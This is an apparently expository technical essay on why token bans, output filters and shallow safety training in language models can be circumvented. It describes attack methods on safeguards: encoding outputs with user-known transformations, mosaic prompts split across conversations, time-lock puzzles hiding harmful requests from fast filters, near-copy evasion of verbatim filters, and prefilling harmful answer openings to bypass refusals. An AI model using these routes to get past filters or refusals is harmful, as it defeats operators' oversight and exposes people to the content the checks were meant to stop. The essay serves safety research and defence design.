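Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. In a sample of 50 deleted pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

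Deleting a whole page for one word removes more text than masking the word during generation, so these percentages do not apply to token bans. They are closer to the effect of an output filter that refuses any answer containing a listed word. Such a filter would refuse long answers more often, because they have more chances to include one. In C4, filtering with the list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

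Replacing the list with a classifier does not remove these errors. Welbl and colleagues reduced toxicity in a model with 1.4 billion parameters by filtering its training data, filtering its output and applying PPLM, separately and in combination. The strongest combinations cut the chance of toxic output on toxic prompts from 87% to 8%, according to Perspective API. The researchers then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each version of the model.

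On average, human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But the scores became much less reliable for the text that still scored high. When Perspective API scored a continuation from a strongly treated model above 0.75, the human raters usually judged it harmless. Many of the false alarms mentioned an identity group. After the strictest filtering of the training data, 30.2% of continuations with scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

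Learned weights and removal scores often rely on such a classifier. If it treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity, "gay" will get a high score and may end up on the list of banned tokens. The filtered models also became worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups. Their losses rose more on tweets in African American English than on those in White-aligned English, and more on text about actresses than about male actors.

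Methods that judge context can also be imprecise. Ngo and colleagues used a language model to find training documents that expressed harmful views, by measuring how likely a hateful sentence was to follow each document. Human reviewers judged 9.4% of the documents it proposed to remove to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of those it proposed to keep. However, 83% of the proposed removals were harmless.

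### An impossibility argument about meaning

Better data could reduce these errors, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can eliminate them if it has to judge meaning from the output alone. A token ban is a syntactic rule, like "do not use any word on this list". They distinguish such rules from semantic rules, such as "do not explain how to commit tax fraud".

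The argument starts from the premise that changing how a harmful message is written does not make it harmless if the reader can change it back. Suppose two friends agree that "The soup is ready" will mean "The surprise party is on Friday". Anyone keeping the party secret must then avoid both sentences.

Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all strings of up to $n$ tokens, let $P$ be the set of permitted strings, and let $g$ be a reversible transformation of strings. The argument has two premises:

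- **Invariance:** If $x$ is forbidden and the user knows how to reverse $g$, then $g(x)$ is forbidden too.
- **Instruction following:** When a user explains $g$ to the model, the model can output $g(x)$ in place of $x$.

The theorem states that if the user may know how to reverse an arbitrary transformation that the filter does not know, then $P$ must be either empty or all of $\Sigma^n$. The filter has to block everything or allow everything. The proof is short:

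1. Suppose some strings are permitted and others are forbidden.
2. Choose a group of permitted strings and an equally large group of forbidden ones, and let $g$ pair each forbidden string with a permitted one.
3. The model now produces a string from the permitted group. By the second premise, it could have produced this string by applying $g$ to its forbidden partner.
4. The user may know how to reverse $g$, so by the first premise the string is forbidden. But it came from the permitted group, which is a contradiction.

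The logic is sound, but the theorem uses a very demanding standard, which rules out any output that could carry a hidden meaning, however unlikely that is. A real filter would be useful if it blocked most harmful answers and few harmless ones, and the theorem puts no limit on how well a filter could do that.

The second premise is also too strong if it covers every transformation. There are about $10^{158}$ ways to map the 100 two-digit strings one-to-one onto themselves, so describing one of these mappings would sometimes take 158 digits. For four-digit strings, it would sometimes take about 35,660 digits. For answers of ordinary length, the descriptions of most transformations would be too long to fit in a prompt. A user could describe a simple swap, such as "write the sentence about soup in place of the sentence about the party", but only if they already knew the secret.

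Transformations with short descriptions are a more realistic threat. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the models of 2023 often made mistakes when applying them, but expected access to code interpreters to fix this, since a program can transform text exactly. They also describe a worst case in which the filter permits only two outputs, and a user could still recover a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, which an operator could easily notice.

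The theorem does not cover defences that use the user's instructions as well as the output, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier. Safety training can also undermine the second premise, since a model that declines to disguise a harmful answer no longer follows the instruction. The theorem does not rule out either defence, though neither is guaranteed to work.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

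Glukhov and colleagues have a further argument that applies even to syntactic rules. A forbidden text $w$ often consists of permitted parts $e_1, \dots, e_k$ arranged in some structure $S$:

$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_k)$$

Suppose a bakery's assistant must not reveal the recipe for its rye loaf. In separate conversations, a customer asks which flour suits rye bread, how hot the oven should be and how long a loaf takes to bake. Each answer is ordinary baking advice, but the customer can combine them to bake the loaf. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. A defence that checks one conversation at a time cannot catch it, because no single conversation contains the forbidden text.

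The method works only for someone who already knows how to put the parts together. A model that lists the alphabet, for example, has supplied the letters of every written secret without revealing any of them. The danger therefore depends on how much of the difficulty is in getting the parts and how much is in assembling them, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend assessing it case by case.

Mosaic prompts are a problem for safety training as well as token bans, because a trained model also sees only the current conversation and would be useless if it refused every question about flour. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with measures such as monitoring users and controlling who has access to what. They also describe a much stricter option, in which the operator approves every possible input and output in advance, but the model would then be little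 more than a lookup table.

### Filters with limited computing power

Glukhov and colleagues' theorem concerns what a filter can determine. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) addresses limits on the filter's computation and proves that some language models have harmful prompts that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

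The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a piece of cryptography that is quick to create and slow to solve. The standard version asks for

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are secret prime numbers. The only known way to solve it without them is to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row, and extra processors do not help. Whoever created the puzzle knows $p$ and $q$ and can first replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

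With $p = 11$, $q = 13$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the slow route takes ten squarings and gives 16. The shortcut reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 64, and six squarings give the same answer. If $t$ were a billion, the slow route would take a billion squarings, but the shortcut would still be fast.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The encrypted message looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of the random numbers that a text generator uses to choose words, which produces an ordinary-looking prompt. The target model recovers the random numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that runs faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot detect anything unusual in the prompt.

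A companion theorem covers output filters. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a standard of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The harm again lies in a hidden message, which is decoded only later, in the outside world.

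Ball and colleagues accept that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, and note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A list of tokens would not help with the outputs that concern them, whose effects are hard to foresee. One example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company drop certain kinds of client.

The table compares the assumptions behind these results with real systems.

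| Assumption | Which result needs it | Do real systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user may know a code that the filter does not | Glukhov and colleagues' theorem | Yes |
| The model can apply any transformation a user explains | Glukhov and colleagues' theorem | Only if the explanation is short enough, and most reliably with a code interpreter |
| The defence judges the output alone | Glukhov and colleagues' theorem | Yes for token bans and simple output filters, no for classifiers that also read the conversation |
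| The defence checks each conversation separately | Mosaic prompts | Usually, unless the operator also monitors users over time |
| The filter is much faster than the model | Ball and colleagues' theorem on prompts | Usually, since operators want cheap filters |
| Time-lock puzzles exist | Both of Ball and colleagues' theorems | Probably, though nobody has proved it |
| The model decodes hidden requests and obeys them | Ball and colleagues' theorem on prompts | Not in ordinary use, because the proof builds a special model for this |

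Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. Their theorems support the narrower claim that external filters cannot guarantee safety for every possible model, and do not show that training can give a model good judgement. In the prompt theorem, the model cooperates with the attacker, and an operator who could reliably train the model not to do this would not need the filter.

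### When the harm is in the string

Supporters of bans can reply that some harms do consist of specific strings. The invariance premise suggests identifying them by asking whether the harm would remain if the model expressed the same content in different words. If it would not, a list can capture it.

Slurs are the clearest case, because much of the injury comes from the word itself. Context still matters somewhat, since members of a group may reclaim a slur. Dodge and colleagues give this as one reason not to delete web pages by word list. Welbl and colleagues are stricter about generated text. They do not consider it safe for a language model to use reclaimed terms, because it has no identity of its own, although they allow for exceptions in some applications. A ban on slurs is therefore easier to defend in a model's output than in its training data, though it would hinder a historian who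 needed an exact quotation.

A copied passage can also be written down as a list of tokens. To prevent word-for-word copying of a song, the operator can forbid its sequence of words and use software to compare the output with the original. A summary of the song would not be a copy. Near copies are difficult because changing one word in each line would avoid an exact match and leave most of the song intact.

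Banning a password as a string does not fully protect it. The ban can stop a model from writing "tulip42", but the model could still describe the word as a Dutch spring flower and say that the number is six times seven. The harm comes from revealing the information, which the model can do in other words. It is safer not to give the model the password at all, in line with the access controls that Glukhov and colleagues recommend.

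Harmful advice about dogs and raisins does the same harm in almost any wording. An operator cannot list every harmful answer instead of single words, because there are far too many. Gemma-3-4B's vocabulary of 262,145 tokens allows about $10^{108}$ sequences of 20 tokens.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to list every harmful response. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, they instead assume an oracle that can label any sequence of tokens as harmful or harmless. The oracle could be a token blacklist, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They use these labels to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. Their software explores some of the possible continuations, favouring those that seem likely to be harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it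 finds.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on how accurately the oracle detects harm. If the oracle is a blacklist, the guarantee gives a minimum probability that a listed token will appear, which may have little to do with harm. The method also assumes that no continuation can make a harmful beginning harmless. That assumption suits a slur or a leaked password, but an oracle that rejected "Raisins are safe for dogs" would also have to reject "Raisins are safe for dogs, according to a dangerous myth."

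## What a model does when its preferred word is banned

Banning a few key words may stop a model from giving a harmful answer, in which case the operator would not have to list every such answer. The model may instead reroute, expressing the same content in other tokens. The outcome depends on how the model had divided its probability among the remaining words.

### A worked example

Suppose some parents don't want a chatbot to tell their children that a birthday present is a puppy. A child asks what the present is, and the model begins its answer with "The present is a". Assume only five words can come next. "Puppy", "dog" and "pup" all give the secret away. So does "small", because the model would continue with "small animal that barks". The fifth word, "secret", makes the sentence a refusal.

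| Next word | No ban | Ban on "puppy" | Ban on "puppy", "dog" and "pup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| puppy | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| dog | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| pup | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| small | 7% | 17.5% | 58.3% |
| secret | 5% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| **Child learns the secret** | **95%** | **87.5%** | **58.3%** |

Banning "puppy" removes 60% of the probability, and softmax divides each of the other values by the remaining 0.40. The child still learns the secret 87.5% of the time. If the parents also ban "dog" and "pup", this falls to 58.3%. They could ban "small" too, but then the model could not describe a cake as small, and a real vocabulary has many other words that could begin a description of the puppy, such as "furry" and "four-legged".

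Now suppose safety training has raised the probability of "secret" to 95% without changing the relative probabilities of the other four words. The table shows how often the child learns the secret.

| Model | No ban | Ban on "puppy" | Ban on all three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 95% | 87.5% | 58.3% |
| With safety training | 5% | 1.9% | 0.4% |

Banning "puppy" divides the odds of revealing the secret by 2.7 in both models. In the untrained model, the odds fall from 19 to 1 to 7 to 1, so the child will very likely still find out. In the trained model, they fall from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 52. With greedy search, the untrained model would write "dog" after the ban, while the trained model would write "secret" with or without the ban.

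In general, let $h$ be the total probability of all the unwanted options and $m$ the probability of those on the ban list. After the ban, the probability of an unwanted option is

$$\frac{h - m}{1 - m}$$

This is zero only if $m = h$, so the list would have to cover every word that could begin an unwanted answer. The formula also describes only one of the many steps in a real answer, and a model that chose "secret" here could still write "secret, but it barks".

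A standard measure of how much the ban changes the model's predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let $p$ be the original distribution and $q$ the distribution after the ban. Every permitted word becomes more likely by the same factor, $1/(1-m)$, so

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{i \notin B} q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i} = -\log(1 - m)$$

With natural logarithms, banning "puppy" gives a divergence of 0.92 in the untrained model and 0.03 in the trained one. Banning all three words raises the untrained model's divergence to 2.12.

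The masked distribution $q$ has the smallest divergence from the model's original distribution $p$ of any distribution that excludes the banned words. For any alternative $r$, $D(r \,\|\, p) = D(r \,\|\, q) - \log(1-m)$, where $m$ is the probability of the banned words under $p$, and $D(r \,\|\, q)$ is never negative. By this measure, masking is therefore the smallest change that removes the words at that step, which helps keep the text fluent.

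The same property makes rerouting likely. "Dog" is four times as likely as "secret" both before and after the ban. A defence meant to produce refusals has to change that ratio. SafeDecoding changes it during generation, while safety training changes it by updating the weights.

### Routes around a banned word

The table lists the main ways a model could still express "puppy". The last column assumes a complete string ban.

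| Route | Example | Does a string ban on "puppy" block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "pup" | No |
| Description | "a small animal that barks" | No |
| Inflected form | "puppies" | No |
| Misspelling | "pupy" | No |
| Another split into tokens | "pup" followed by "py" | Yes |
| Another language | "cucciolo", in Italian | No |
| Another notation | "p-u-p-p-y", or a dog emoji | No |

An operator can add inflected forms, common misspellings, and translations into a few languages to the list of banned words. Descriptions used in place of a banned word are much harder to cover because they consist of ordinary words that the model needs for other purposes.

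Models replace banned words with synonyms so reliably that researchers have used word bans to produce paraphrases. *ParaBank* (2019) generated paraphrases by machine translation, with lists of words that each output had to include or avoid. For example, if a system has translated a sentence as "He dodged the ball", banning "dodge" should produce something like "He avoided the ball". An efficient version of this technique made it practical to process hundreds of millions of sentences.

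When a banned word has no close synonym, a model may fail to express the same meaning another way. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post about the text adventure game AI Dungeon, describes asking GPT-3 for the capital of France with a strong negative bias on the tokens for "Paris" and a variant. GPT-3 gave the useless answer "France is a country". A more capable model might have written "the city with the Eiffel Tower". AI Dungeon used the same setting to let players ban words from their stories, where players usually just want different wording.

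A model can write a word using different tokens from its usual ones even when the word isn't banned. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) bracketed 5% of the words in news articles, excluding very common words, and asked open-weight models to replace the bracketed words. Across more than 11,000 trials, some of the replacements were the same words in different tokens. For example, "unbelievable", normally a single token, came back as "un", "bel" and "ievable".

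A ban on the usual token for "unbelievable" would miss the word when it is split into tokens in an unusual way. Ayoobi and colleagues did not ban any words, though, so their results don't show how often a ban would lead to such a split. Some of the changes affected only the space before a word. The brackets may have contributed to these, because removing a bracket can change which token the word needs.

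### Banned words in translation

Translation is a good setting for studying rerouting because the system still has to express the source sentence's meaning when a word is banned. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of keeping listed words out of English-to-Czech translations. Czech words change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so a word can appear in many forms.

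In one method, researchers added a list of forbidden words to the end of each English sentence and trained a translation system on correct translations that did not contain those words. To test it, they had the system translate news sentences without restrictions and listed every word in its output that was missing from the human translation. They then asked it for a new translation that avoided the listed words.

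| Training method | Listed words that reappeared exactly | Listed words that reappeared in any form |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of whole words | 9% | 34% |
| Lists of word stems | 22% | 39% |

When whole words were banned, the system appeared to avoid them 91% of the time, but another quarter of the banned words came back in a different form. In one sentence with eight banned words, four reappeared with different endings and a fifth, the Czech word for "discussion", with an alternative spelling.

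The researchers trained the system on word stems, hoping it would learn to avoid every form of a word. Instead, the share of words that reappeared in any form rose from 34% to 39%, so by this measure the training made the problem worse. The researchers present the result as a partial success because the gap between this share and the share that reappeared exactly shrank from 25 to 17 percentage points, but it shrank because more words reappeared exactly.

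These figures concern a trained rule rather than a token ban. They show that training can also teach a model to avoid one form of a word while still using the word in other forms, much as DPO taught a model to describe purple without naming it.

Jon and colleagues also tested a ban during decoding. Their software tracked several candidate translations and discarded any that contained a listed word. At the strictest setting, 3% to 9% of the listed words still appeared in the output. This may be partly because the researchers counted capitalised and uncapitalised forms as the same word, while the ban may not have. Unusual token splits may also have contributed. In one translation by the trained system, an opening quotation mark changed how the next word split into tokens, so it no longer matched the list.

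The effect on translation quality depended on which words were banned. The table shows results for the whole-word version of the ban on 50 sentences, each with many human translations. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. COMET is a trained measure of quality, and higher is better.

| Banned words | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 0.60 |
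| Words missing from the human translation | 49.4 | 0.58 |
| Every word in the first translation except very common ones | 8.7 | 0.06 |

In the second row, a human translator had managed without each banned word, so a good alternative usually existed. The ban even improved the overlap with the human translations, partly because the researchers had used one of those translations to choose the banned words. In the third row, the ban removed most of the vocabulary the system needed, and the translations were very poor. Rerouting therefore stops working well only when the list is very broad.

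### Conveying a word without saying it

The game of Taboo tests rerouting even more directly, because the player has to convey a word without describing it in the most obvious ways. Candussio and colleagues checked whether descriptions followed the rules and measured how much of the meaning they preserved.

The researchers gave each description to a judge, either Gemma-3-4B itself or gpt-oss-20b, and asked it to name the target word. They then ranked the judge's most probable next tokens and checked the rank of the target's first token. The table covers Gemma's descriptions of all 194 cards.

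| Measure | No restriction | Instruction only | Static token ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description follows the rules | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% |
| Target in Gemma's top ten | 24.7% | 11.3% | 17.5% |
| Target in gpt-oss's top ten | 9.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| Target is either judge's first choice | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the ban, the judges kept most of their ability to recover the target. It appeared in the Gemma judge's top ten 71% as often as without restrictions, and in gpt-oss's top ten 83% as often. Telling the model what to avoid reduced recovery more than the ban did, perhaps because the model then wrote vaguer descriptions, as Candussio and colleagues suggest.

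The judges' absolute success was very low, and neither ever ranked the target first, partly because they were poor guessers. When they guessed from human descriptions of ten of the words, the target reached Gemma's top ten for 30% of the descriptions and gpt-oss's for about 1%. Other people guessing from human descriptions were right 95% of the time if the writer had answered spontaneously and 85% if the writer had taken time to think.

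People identified the target from 38.1% of the descriptions that models wrote under constraints during generation. This figure combines the static ban with a version that backtracks after a forbidden word. Models could therefore sometimes convey the target without the banned word, but their descriptions lost much of the information that a person would have conveyed. People identified fewer targets from descriptions written from instructions alone, but the difference may be due to chance. The published percentages fit 24 correct guesses out of 63 with constraints and 15 out of 64 with instructions alone, too small a gap to be statistically significant.

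Some of the failures were bad descriptions. Gemma described "semolina" as a small, often salty drop of liquid, such as a tear. The researchers judged 25 of 160 descriptions, across all methods, to be inappropriate in this way.

The study also found that, with constraints during generation, 6.35% of the descriptions (which would be 4 out of 63) switched from Italian into another language. Descriptions written from instructions stayed in Italian.

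Banning some words can also make a model more likely to use another word it shouldn't. With its reasoning switched off, gpt-oss-20b gave away the target word in 12.9% of its unrestricted descriptions and 17.5% of those under the static ban. The ban masked related words, which often left the target as the most obvious choice. An operator who bans a few harmful terms could similarly push the model towards another that isn't on the list.

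### Taking away the first choice at every word

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more severe restriction than a fixed list of banned tokens. Whenever the model's most probable next token would begin a new word, the software masks that token and picks the next most probable one, then lets the model finish the word without further masking. Stronger versions mask the top two, four or eight tokens.

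They measure the pressure on the model as "injected surprisal", the difference in log probability between the token it wanted and the token it got:

$$\Delta S = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{preferred token})}{p(\text{chosen token})}$$

For an untrained model that has to write "dog" (20%) instead of "puppy" (60%), this is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits.

The main test used GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. The researchers took the problems that each model solved normally and measured how many it still solved with the mask. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned versions, which were further trained to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The table shows results for masking only the top choice.

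| Model | Base version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39% | 85% |

The aligned 32-billion-parameter model kept 93% of its correct answers when the software repeatedly removed its preferred way of starting a word. With the top eight choices masked, it kept 74%, compared with 13% for the base version. Larger models were generally better at working around the masking, but the 72-billion-parameter versions did worse than the 32-billion ones.

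Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, since alignment made almost no difference. Few of the aligned version's failures were simple arithmetic errors. More often it failed to finish, in one case repeating that 60/2 is 30 until it reached the length limit. Allowing longer answers didn't help. The larger Llama-3.1-70B did benefit from alignment. With the mask, the aligned version kept 75% of its normal accuracy, while the base version kept 36%.

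These results probably overstate how well the models can paraphrase. The mask can miss numerals and words attached to punctuation, so the model may keep much of the arithmetic it needs. Because the mask removes tokens rather than words, a model could also write the intended word by starting with a shorter piece. The evaluation used only 100 problems for the largest models, and it scored the final number without checking whether the explanation was clear.

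Accuracy also depends on where in a word the mask falls. In a separate test on 100 problems, Gemma-3-12B had 81% accuracy when the software masked tokens at the start of words, but 1% when it masked tokens in the middle. This is a reason to prefer string bans that go back to the start of a forbidden word, since a ban that blocks only the last piece can leave the model with half a word and no sensible way to finish it. An ordinary ban list would cause this far less often than the test did.

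### Why code is different from prose

Kamijo and colleagues ran the same test on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. In all but one combination of model and setting, they report that the model solved none of the tasks it normally solved. In the exception, the aligned Llama-3.1-8B solved 1 of 102.

A sentence about a puppy can usually begin in several ways, but a Python program must use the language's exact keywords. If the software masks "return" when a function needs to return a value, "give back" will not work. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that code has almost no alternative words at these points.

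That conclusion fits their test, which removed the preferred token at the start of every word, but it would be too strong for an ordinary ban list. A programmer who cannot use "for" can often write the same loop with "while". Variable names are even easier to change, because either "price" or "cost" works if the program uses it consistently.

A ban on variable names or comments in code would therefore be easy to get around, because the model can choose others. Banning essential keywords would stop most useful programs along with the harmful ones, because both need them. A ban is more promising for a specific name that the model can't change, such as that of a function in an outside library, but the operator still has to check whether another function does the same thing.

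Banning a few words in prose restricts a model much less than removing its first choice at every word, so a large aligned model would probably still get most of its meaning across. This also suggests that word bans become less effective as models improve, because better models are better at finding another way to say something. Kamijo and colleagues tested only open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, and no comparable results are available for the most capable commercial models.

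### Near copies of a forbidden passage

A ban should work better against copying, because the forbidden text is a fixed string. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced MemFree, a decoding method designed to stop models from reproducing their training data. At each step, the software checks whether the next token would complete a run of ten tokens on its list. If so, it sets that token's probability to zero, and the model chooses another.

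The list in their experiments contained every ten-token run that appeared at least ten times in the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. To make the checks fast, the software stores the list in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses a listed run but occasionally flags an unlisted one. The researchers reduced the filter to 1.6 gigabytes by leaving out runs that were not repeated.

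Researchers tested MemFree by giving GPT-Neo models with up to six billion parameters the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data, then comparing the next 50 tokens the models generated with the original text. MemFree kept every listed run of tokens out of the output. The continuations became much less similar to the original on average, but some were still close copies.

Suppose every ten-word run in the nursery rhyme "Mary had a little lamb, its fleece was white as snow" is banned, with each word counted as one token and the comma ignored. The first nine words are allowed, but "as" would complete a banned run, so the model might write "white like snow" instead. Every ten-word run that includes "like" differs from the original, so the model can copy the next nine words before the ban has any effect. Changing one word in every ten satisfies the rule and leaves 90% of the rhyme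 intact.

Ippolito and colleagues describe changes of this kind, including misspellings, different punctuation or spacing, and "&" in place of "and". The worked example suggests that when the mask removes the next token of a memorised passage, a small variation may be the most probable alternative. The text before it still strongly resembles the original, so the model returns to the original wording. This explanation is simpler than the paper's description of the models as "cheating" the filter. In 0.16% of cases, the ban made the continuation noticeably more similar to the source.

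In 2022, a commercial filter in GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had the same weakness. Users could switch it on to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With the filter on, Copilot still reproduced a well-known function with its variable names in French, as well as near copies with different capitalization or spacing. Unlike MemFree, the filter blocked whole suggestions, but it too relied on close matches.

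Shorter runs would catch more near copies but also block more common phrases. The researchers tried a looser definition, which counted a continuation as memorised if its BLEU score against the original was above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, this found twice as many memorised passages as exact matching did in the output of undefended models. They warn that the looser definition would also flag some text that people would not consider copied.

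### From harmless tasks to harmful requests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a plain token ban on a benchmark of harmful requests. Kamijo and colleagues suggest using their mask to examine how robust refusals are, but don't report doing so. The claim that a model would still give a harmful answer by using tokens that aren't banned is therefore an inference from harmless tasks. The weak effect of word banning in Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 experiment offers some support, but that experiment measured offensive continuations, not answers to dangerous requests.

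One reason bans might work better on harmful requests than on the tasks above is that a safety-trained model often has a refusal among its likely alternatives. In Taboo or translation, the task is to convey a meaning, so after a ban almost all the remaining probability is on other ways of conveying it. If a jailbreak has made a harmful opening only slightly more likely than a refusal, banning that opening could be enough to bring the refusal back. That benefit would come from the training as well as the ban.

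The other reason is that rerouting loses detail. Someone who reads "small animal that barks" still learns the secret about the puppy, but a bread recipe that replaces every ingredient with a vague description may produce a bad loaf. A harmful answer that depends on exact names or quantities could likewise become much less useful, even if the model never refuses.

However, the harmless tests may underestimate how much content would get past a ban when the user is actively helping. In the Taboo study, people read one description and guessed, without asking the model any questions. A user who wants a harmful answer can ask what a vague phrase means or suggest another word for the model to use.

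In a direct test, researchers would give the same harmful requests to a model with and without the ban, and judge whether its answers were still useful for causing harm. They would need to repeat this on models with and without safety training. If the ban worked only on the safety-trained models, most of the protection would come from their existing tendency to refuse.

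## Whether safety training goes deeper than token preferences

Safety training could teach a model little more than a preference for certain words. If it mainly raises the scores of openings such as "I cannot", it differs from a token ban or a logit bias only in degree. An attacker who got past the opening would then be using much the same model as before the training.

In the birthday present example, training raised the probability that the model would begin its answer with "secret" from 5% to 95%. Adding about 5.9 to the logit of "secret" at that position would have the same effect. If training changed nothing else, then whenever an answer did begin "The present is a small", the model would continue with "animal that barks" as readily as before.

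Even this model would make "secret" more likely only when the child asks about the present, whereas a fixed logit bias would do so in every context. The disagreement is about how much of the answer the training affects.

### The effect of training at each position

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this by comparing the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They took 330 harmful requests and used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 to write a harmful answer to each. They then fed these answers to both versions of each model, one token at a time, and calculated how far apart the two sets of predictions were:

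$$D_k = D\bigl(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the birthday example, the divergence would be 2.65 at the word "secret" and zero at every later position. The real models showed a milder version of this pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than over the rest. Qi and colleagues call this concentration in the early tokens shallow alignment.

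Llama-2-7B-chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with the refusal phrases "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers tested how much these openings matter by making the base models, which had no safety training, start their answers with them. The table shows how often the complete answer was harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
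|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a forced opening, the safety-trained versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. Forcing the base models to open with a five-word apology therefore made them about as safe as the trained ones on this test. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that detailed help rarely follows an apology.

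When an attacker wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. These figures count only answers that GPT-4 gave its highest harm rating. Even after 40 harmful tokens, 43% of the answers fell short of that rating, so some protection may remain after a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether protecting the opening of an answer would keep the rest safe. Training Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones, mainly for the first five tokens, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

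The behavioural tests, which force the opening of an answer and record how each model continues, are stronger evidence than the divergence alone. Many tokens in the middle of an answer are easy to predict, so two models can give them similar probabilities for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Why the effect fades after the opening

Ordinary training data does little to change a model's predictions later in a response. Example refusals don't usually begin with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, and once it starts nearly all of them with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that the reward could penalise.

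The arithmetic of a whole response allows the same shortcut. If $h$ is a harmful answer and $h_1$ is its first token, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability that a model gives a complete harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Safety training can bring this product almost to zero by lowering only the first probability. The model would then still finish the answer nearly 100% of the time if someone supplied the first token.

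*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that supervised training and DPO, starting from a base model, mainly change the early tokens. Once a language model has started an answer in one direction, it tends to continue that way, and its predictions become more confident. Confident predictions respond weakly to training because the derivative of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%.

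### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the effect of safety training by teaching the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Their training examples started with the beginning of a harmful answer, then switched to a refusal. In a harmless equivalent, the answer to "Can my dog have chocolate?" would begin "Yes, chocolate is" and then switch abruptly to "No, chocolate is bad for dogs."

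The training minimised

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\bigr] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\bigr]$$

- $r$ is a refusal, and $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer to the request $x$.
- Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.
- $x'$ is a harmless request, and $y'$ is the original model's answer to it. This part of the loss preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.
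- $\alpha$ was 0.2, so most of the weight was on harmless requests.

This objective avoids weak training signals at later positions. After a harmful opening, the original model assigns a very low probability to a refusal, so the loss on the refusal's first word is large and strongly corrects the model at that position.

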